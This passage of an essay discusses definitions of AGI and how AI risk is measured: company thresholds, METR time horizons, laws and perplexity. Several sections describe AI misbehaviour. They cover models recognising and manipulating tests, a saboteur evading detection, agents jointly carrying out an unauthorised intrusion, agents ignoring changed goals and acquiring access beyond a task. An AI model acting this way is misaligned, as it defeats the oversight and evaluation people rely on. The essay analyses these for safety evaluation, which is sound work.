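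According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), developers of a typical AI system make at least 50 choices that the system doesn't work out for itself, and users add more when they word a prompt. In Kriuk's view, a model that needs this help has not fully adapted to the task on its own. That seems right when an expert spends a day refining a prompt, but it is less convincing for an ordinary request, since people need instructions too.

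The last choice is what the definition is for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists four purposes for a definition of AGI: deciding whether a threshold has been reached, giving people a common vocabulary, forecasting, and triggering precautions early. The AI agent gets "depends" for goals because the tests give mixed results. A regulator and a judge could agree on every fact about the agent and still reasonably treat that result differently. The regulator might want an early warning and so count "depends" as a yes, accepting some false alarms, while a judge deciding whether a company has met a condition in a contract would want clearer evidence.

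### Carnap's answer: choose the most useful definition

Carnap's method of replacing a loose everyday word with a more exact one is called explication. Chen uses his four tests to judge six definitions of intelligence, then proposes a seventh. Chen gives the verdicts in words, not numbers, and they come to roughly this:

| Definition of intelligence | Similar to ordinary use | Exact | Helpful to science | Simple |
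|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Too narrow | Yes | Yes for people, doubtful for AI | No |
| Solving complex problems | Partly | No, because "complex" is vague | Less so for very capable systems | Yes |
| Gaining reward | No | Partly | Not for comparing people with AI | Yes |
| Adapting to environments | Too broad | It can be | Limited, because nobody can test every environment | Yes |
| Learning efficiently | No | Doubtful | Mostly | No |
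| Predicting | Incomplete | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting and benefiting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly less |

Defining intelligence as the ability to predict does well on most of the tests. But by that definition, a weather-forecasting program would be intelligent, and two people who both expected rain would be equally intelligent even if only one took an umbrella. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from predictions to the definition. Chen also distinguishes quick predictions, such as those we make when dodging a truck, from slower ones in which we imagine what might happen and revise our expectations.

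Chollet's formula for learning efficiency divides by experience, so a system scores lower if it needs more examples. This leaves Chen's objection to the criterion open to challenge. Chen argues that it assumes unlimited data, and that it would rank AI systems far above people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of examples so quickly.

Chen's definition combines two abilities without explaining how to weigh them. Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One cuts back on olive oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out. Chen considers the second person more intelligent, although both predicted the same thing. Chen accepts that "more intelligent" can mean either better at predicting or better at benefiting from predictions. We therefore can't rank an excellent forecaster who rarely acts against a trader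 who profits from rough guesses. Carnap found a similar problem with probability and concluded that the word covered two different concepts.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a benefit. Chen admits that an animal licking its wound looks intelligent to someone who thinks this helps the wound heal, but not to someone who thinks it causes infection. With an AI agent, we would have to decide whether a benefit to its user counts. Chen concludes that today's commercial agents lack both the slower kind of prediction and the pursuit of benefit. The claim about prediction is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has written programs to simulate a game and checked its predictions against what happened. If we added Chen's definition to the table as a ninth column, the AI agent would probably get another "depends".

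Carnap's method, however, allows more than one replacement for the same word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, several exact replacements can exist side by side for different purposes, and none of them is the correct one. Carnap himself distinguished two senses in which evidence can confirm a theory, by making it likely or by making it likelier than before. A test that raises the chance that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 20% confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. Confusing the two senses had led to the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. Separating skill from learning would likewise end much of the argument about the chess engine, which is very skilled but does no learning.

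The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept only changes the subject. Someone who wonders whether crows are intelligent may not accept a prediction score as an answer. Carnap replied that many such problems come from unclear language and disappear when we state them more precisely. This is at least partly true of the question about crows, because once we know which problems they can solve, how quickly they learn and what they do when a familiar method fails, it is hard to say what else we would need to find out.

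A definition that works well in science may be wrong for a contract or a law. Brun (2016) describes explication as redesigning concepts to improve theories, and separates this from making words more exact for purely practical reasons. So one definition could replace the others for a particular scientific purpose, but that is no reason to expect it to replace them for every purpose.

### Gallie's answer: expect the argument to continue

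Carnap's approach works best when people are willing to give up a definition for a more useful one. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people will never do this for some words, such as "art" and "democracy". He imagined a bowling competition without points or judges, where the team that plays best is the champion. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy and another on spin. Each team's supporters know that the others judge by different standards, but they think their own are right and try to persuade everyone else. Although they can give good reasons, no argument will ever settle which team is the champion.

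A concept contested in this way must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and it must be able to change in unpredictable ways. People must also know that others use the word differently, and defend their own use. Intelligence fits this description quite well. Calling someone intelligent is usually praise, people disagree about how much learning matters compared with success, and AI keeps producing cases that nobody foresaw when the older definitions were written.

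Gallie then considers the objection that the teams are playing different games, and each is the best at its own. He answers that they are playing the same game if they all developed their styles by imitating the same earlier team or tradition, and still accept it as the model of how to play.

In arguments about AGI, the adult human could be this shared model. Arguments about plants may not share it, since Trewavas doesn't judge plants by how much they resemble people. If he and Hendrycks disagreed about whether a plant is intelligent, they might mean different things by the word, and using two words would end the dispute. The disagreement between Hendrycks and Chollet looks more like the competition Gallie describes, since both start from human intelligence and emphasise different parts of it.

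*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses only Gallie's prediction that more evidence alone will not end the argument, and leaves open whether intelligence meets all of his conditions. It sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, then applies them to the claim, common from 2023 to 2025, that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many individual mental tasks.

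| What counts as an achievement | Verdict on the claim, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | True, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of levels | Below the level that most people mean by AGI |
| A full profile of mental abilities | False, because of serious gaps such as memory |
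| Efficient learning of new skills | False |
| Nothing, because no shared definition is possible | No verdict |

The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the same standard as Hendrycks and colleagues, a well-educated adult. They require a system to match that adult in all ten domains, whereas the claim is only that it beats the adult at many separate tasks. A system could do that and still fall short in some of the domains.

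One researcher chose the definitions and judged them all, so *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* can't show that other people would reach the same verdicts. The evidence has also changed. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version of the test, but models have since matched the human baseline on the third version. That removes one of the main reasons for the verdict on efficient learning.

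Gallie's prediction therefore needs a qualification. We can't use evidence to decide which definition to adopt, but it can change what follows from a definition we already have. Sometimes it also leads people to abandon a standard, as many did with chess. That was a reasonable response to learning that a machine could play excellent chess and have no other abilities, although a critic could call it moving the goalposts.

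### Should we stop talking about AGI?

If the argument can't be settled, we could stop having it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, don't propose banning the term, but they want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal. They argue that talk of AGI makes six existing problems worse:

- A shared word makes people think they agree about goals when they don't.
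- Vague goals make it harder to design good experiments or to show that a claim is wrong.
- Researchers present choices about values as if they were purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck can decide which goals researchers pursue.
- Calling a system "general" lets its makers put off deciding what it is for.
- The people whom AI affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

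The fifth problem, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt", is the most relevant to definitions. The name is an analogy with the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts. They count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and whether it can cope with new data. A system could improve on one of these and get worse on another. Engineers also normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, which is impossible if its makers say it works in any environment.

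They mainly recommend replacing the one large goal with many specific ones. For example, a hospital might want a program that finds broken bones in X-rays of small children, and doctors could test whether it does so without deciding whether it is intelligent.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions, such as DeepMind's levels, might solve some of the problems, but they think the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that even a careful definition would encourage hype. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. But people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so disagreement alone can't be the reason to give up AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that disagreement about privacy and fairness can be useful.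 Their stronger argument is that we already have good ways to find out whether a product meets its users' needs.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are more hostile to the term. They argue that its vagueness suits executives who want investment and public money without accountability. They cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's climate emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They advise anyone who hears a promise or warning of AGI to ask what social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

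That is a sensible question to ask about a sales pitch, but a speaker can have a selfish motive and still be right. Hanna and Bender also say chatbots are proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. This describes how language models are trained, but it is a poor guide to their abilities, which now include proving famous theorems and learning unfamiliar games.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has answered the complaint that AGI is vague by comparing it to a place without clear borders. People can tell they are getting close to such a place even if they disagree about where it begins. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps start, but a driver heading south from Munich is clearly approaching them.

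This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the term only because it has no exact threshold. It works less well when people use the term for different things, as Americans use the name Springfield for many different towns. In 2026 AI systems came much closer to AGI in the sense of learning new games as efficiently as people, but they did not come equally close to AGI in Gubrud's sense, which includes physical work. Anyone who says that AGI is near can avoid this confusion by saying which definition they mean.

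## What should a discussion of AI safety measure?

People can say that AGI is near, and which definition they mean, without saying what could go wrong. A program that can only design proteins meets no definition of AGI, but it might help a terrorist develop a toxin. A generally intelligent system that only suggests crossword answers to a person who checks them could do very little harm.

Generality still affects risk. A complicated crime takes many skills, and a general system has fewer weaknesses to stop it partway. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Companies also give general systems more kinds of work, which creates more opportunities for harm. But a tester can examine those skills and opportunities without deciding whether the system counts as AGI.

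### Five properties that affect risk

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. At least five properties affect how much harm the agent could do:

| Property | Meaning | What the company would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system can do | Could it forge an invoice that would fool the accountants? |
| Propensity | What it tends to do | How often would it try? |
| Goal-directedness | How fully it uses its abilities to pursue a goal | If one forgery failed, would it try another way? |
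| Autonomy | How much it does without guidance or approval | How many payments does it make before anyone checks? |
| Access | The data, money, computers and tools within its reach | Which accounts can it pay from? |

Goal-directedness is one kind of propensity, and more of it is not always better. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical rules limit how far people should pursue a goal. Making money is good, for example, but not by fraud.

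An overall intelligence score can hide all five properties. Here are two imaginary systems with the same average score:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 90 | 70 |
| Medicine | 90 | 70 |
| Law | 90 | 70 |
| Computer security | 30 | 90 |
| **Average score** | **75** | **75** |
| Tasks per year that give it a chance to break into a computer | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of those tasks on which it tries | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
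| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 40% |
| **Expected break-ins per year** | **0.002** | **40** |

The last row is the product of the three rows above it. System B causes 20,000 times as many break-ins because it has 100 times as many opportunities, tries 10 times as often and succeeds 20 times as often. If its owner cut its opportunities to 1,000 tasks, the expected number of break-ins would fall from 40 to 0.4 without any change to the model. If a person also reviewed each action and stopped nine attempts in ten, the expected number would fall to 0.04.

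This multiplication is less reliable for real risks. A system that is good at breaking into computers may also be good at hiding its attempts, so the tester's estimate of how often it tries could be too low.

### Which of the five criteria are worth measuring?

Each of the five criteria for intelligence has a counterpart in safety, usually a narrower one. For recognising the environment, the counterpart is whether a system can tell when it is being tested. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects models to become better at this. Mistakes in recognising ordinary objects may make a model less useful, but a model that can recognise tests could behave well only during them, which would make the other safety measurements unreliable.

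MacDermott and colleagues call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. Safety researchers also need to know which goal a system is pursuing, because an agent that works persistently to fix security flaws can be as goal-directed as one that exploits them.

An AI system can be dangerous without generating its own electricity. It matters more whether it acquires computing power, money or passwords that its task doesn't require. Most goals may give a system some reason to do so, but we can't predict from theory alone whether a particular system will. A tester could give an agent a job that needs one computer, leave the passwords to ten others where it can find them, and see whether it uses them.

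Cooperation between AI agents is usually welcome, but agents can also help each other break rules. Researchers who test one agent at a time could miss this. In July 2026, many AI agents acted together in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the intrusion as a reason for stronger safety standards.

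Of the criteria for general intelligence, tool use has the most direct counterpart in AI safety. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is more dangerous if it can also run programs and connect to the bank. Testers therefore need results with and without each tool, as they do when comparing AI systems with people.

### The thresholds AI companies use

The largest AI companies have policies that describe dangerous abilities and the precautions each one calls for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, has four thresholds:

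- **Known weapons.** The system can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- **New weapons.** A well-funded team could use the system to develop new weapons of this kind without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.
- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and in secret.
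- **Automated research.** The system can do the work of large, first-rate research teams, or greatly accelerate it, in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

The sabotage threshold depends on a model's access, autonomy and goal-directedness as well as its capability, so the same model could cross it at one company and not at another. Anthropic thinks the threshold applies mainly to systems that AI companies use internally, because these could influence how their successors are trained and tested.

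The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. The threshold describes what the model could do, and the remaining risk depends on whether the safeguards work.

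According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety framework by August, and its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the automation of AI research. It also includes a more tentative threshold for models that could reason well enough, and secretly enough, to undermine human control.

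None of these thresholds requires anyone to decide whether a system is AGI, but the threshold for automated AI research needs something like a general measure. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

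In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the growth of "aggregate capabilities", not in researchers' productivity. Measuring whether aggregate capabilities are growing twice as fast requires some way to add different abilities together.

The estimates are already close to this threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, a range that extends well to either side of the threshold. In February, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

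### How long a task can an AI system finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express AI ability in units that people can understand. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

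Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, has people do the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve shows why the horizon shrinks when we require more reliability. These are the horizons for an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

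| Required reliability | Horizon if s = 1 | Horizon if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, METR had estimated horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

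The second figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks, and few of the rest were very long. Several newer models have come out since, and measurement is still difficult. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

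The same proportional increase in the time people need for a task can add different amounts of difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

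Horizons also depend on the type of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% reliability. For 1 September 2026, the projection gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's. The companies' figures are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

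The true gap could be smaller, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But a gap is plausible, because a computer can mark most benchmark tasks right or wrong, while ordinary company work often has unclear aims and unfinished parts. METR also warned in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that its original tasks covered only software and research, and it looked for similar trends in areas such as self-driving.

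How much reliability matters for safety depends on the danger. A criminal who can keep trying needs very little. If each attempt to break into a computer has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88%. A system that is secretly sabotaging its owner needs much more, because it has to avoid notice every time. If it has a 90% chance of escaping notice each time, its chance of getting through 20 independent actions undetected is only 12%. A 50% horizon can therefore understate the danger from an attacker and overstate the danger from a saboteur.

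### What will the system do when it has the chance?

Time horizons and most company thresholds measure capability, not propensities. Burnell and colleagues note that propensities include how readily a system takes risks and how well it fits human values.

In one simple test of propensity, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down when it reached a certain height, and watched whether the models tried again or gave up. Such persistence is useful when the task is legitimate, but worrying if the obstacle is a security control. Other tests check whether an agent keeps to its instructions. In share-trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, for example, some agents kept pursuing profit after the researchers changed the goal to reducing emissions.

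Companies now test a model's propensities before they use it themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes alignment tests and close monitoring for models that its own staff use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Anthropic has promised to report on its systems' propensities as well as their capabilities.

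Rare behaviour is difficult to rule out. If a model attempts no sabotage in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with that rate would attempt sabotage about 3,000 times in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If a model can do this, even a million tests without sabotage would be weak evidence of how it behaves at work.

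Evidence about what a model can do is more reliable than evidence about what it tends to do, because a model that can't break into a bank won't do so whatever its tendencies. This holds only if testers have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. As models become more capable, safety arguments have to rest less on what they can't do and more on what they tend to do, on monitoring and on limited access.

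### Which models do the laws cover?

Lawmakers need a rule that a company can apply before anyone has tested the model thoroughly. The EU and California both based their rules on a broad description of generality and the amount of training computation, rather than on AGI.

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as those that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it has access to.

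California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers "frontier models", which are trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident involving weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Companies' own policies influenced laws like this one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

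A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's, though its abilities would be the same in both places. Training compute is easy to count, which suits a law, but it becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and California's threshold would no longer cover it.

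### The case for a general measure

Someone has to think of a specific danger before anyone can test for it, so Pachocki proposes that companies also track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity means better prediction. AI models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

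Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today". He proposes that companies agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

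This is a strong argument for having some general measure. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together from one model to the next, so a large rise in an overall score is a reason to expect changes in abilities that nobody has tested. OpenAI's leaders also need such a measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a company can't enforce such limits without a way to compare the two.

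### The case against it

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, on OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although almost three years separate them. In that time models learned to reason through long problems, mostly because of training that came after the stage perplexity measures. Anyone relying on perplexity as a warning would have missed this change. The figures may also be unreliable, since OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

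Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated this gap for models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, overall ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Researchers can correct for this by measuring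 perplexity per word or per character. Cheating is harder to prevent, because a developer could probably make its model's perplexity worse while barely affecting the abilities it cares about, as Zach Stein-Perlman commented on the same post.

A different general measure might avoid these faults, but it would still be an average. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill predicts similar skills much less well in AI than in people. This is compatible with a strong general factor, because newer models can be better than older ones at almost everything and still have unexpected strengths and weaknesses. Even a perfect forecast of the average would not show whether the next model will be better at biology or at deception. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection to OpenAI's graph, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

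### What evidence would decide?

Researchers could settle much of this question by listing the dangerous abilities that surprised developers and checking whether a sharp rise in a general intelligence score came before them. Suppose that 5 of 20 new models showed a sharp rise and 6 of the 20 had an unexpected dangerous ability. By chance, we would expect one or two of those 6 to be among the 5 with a sharp rise. If four were, the general score would be a useful warning.

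The researchers would have to choose the score and define a sharp rise beforehand; otherwise they could pick whichever version fitted best. They would also have to compare the score with simpler warning signs, such as training compute and the results of existing tests for specific dangers. If those gave the same warnings just as early, the general measure would add nothing. Such a study needs other companies to publish figures like OpenAI's, and there may have been too few surprises so far for a firm answer.

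A second comparison would be between models with nearly the same general score. If they also had similar abilities in biology and cybersecurity, a general measure could replace some of the specific tests. If they differed as much as system A and system B, evaluators would still have good reason to run more tests when the score rose, but they could never skip tests because it was low.
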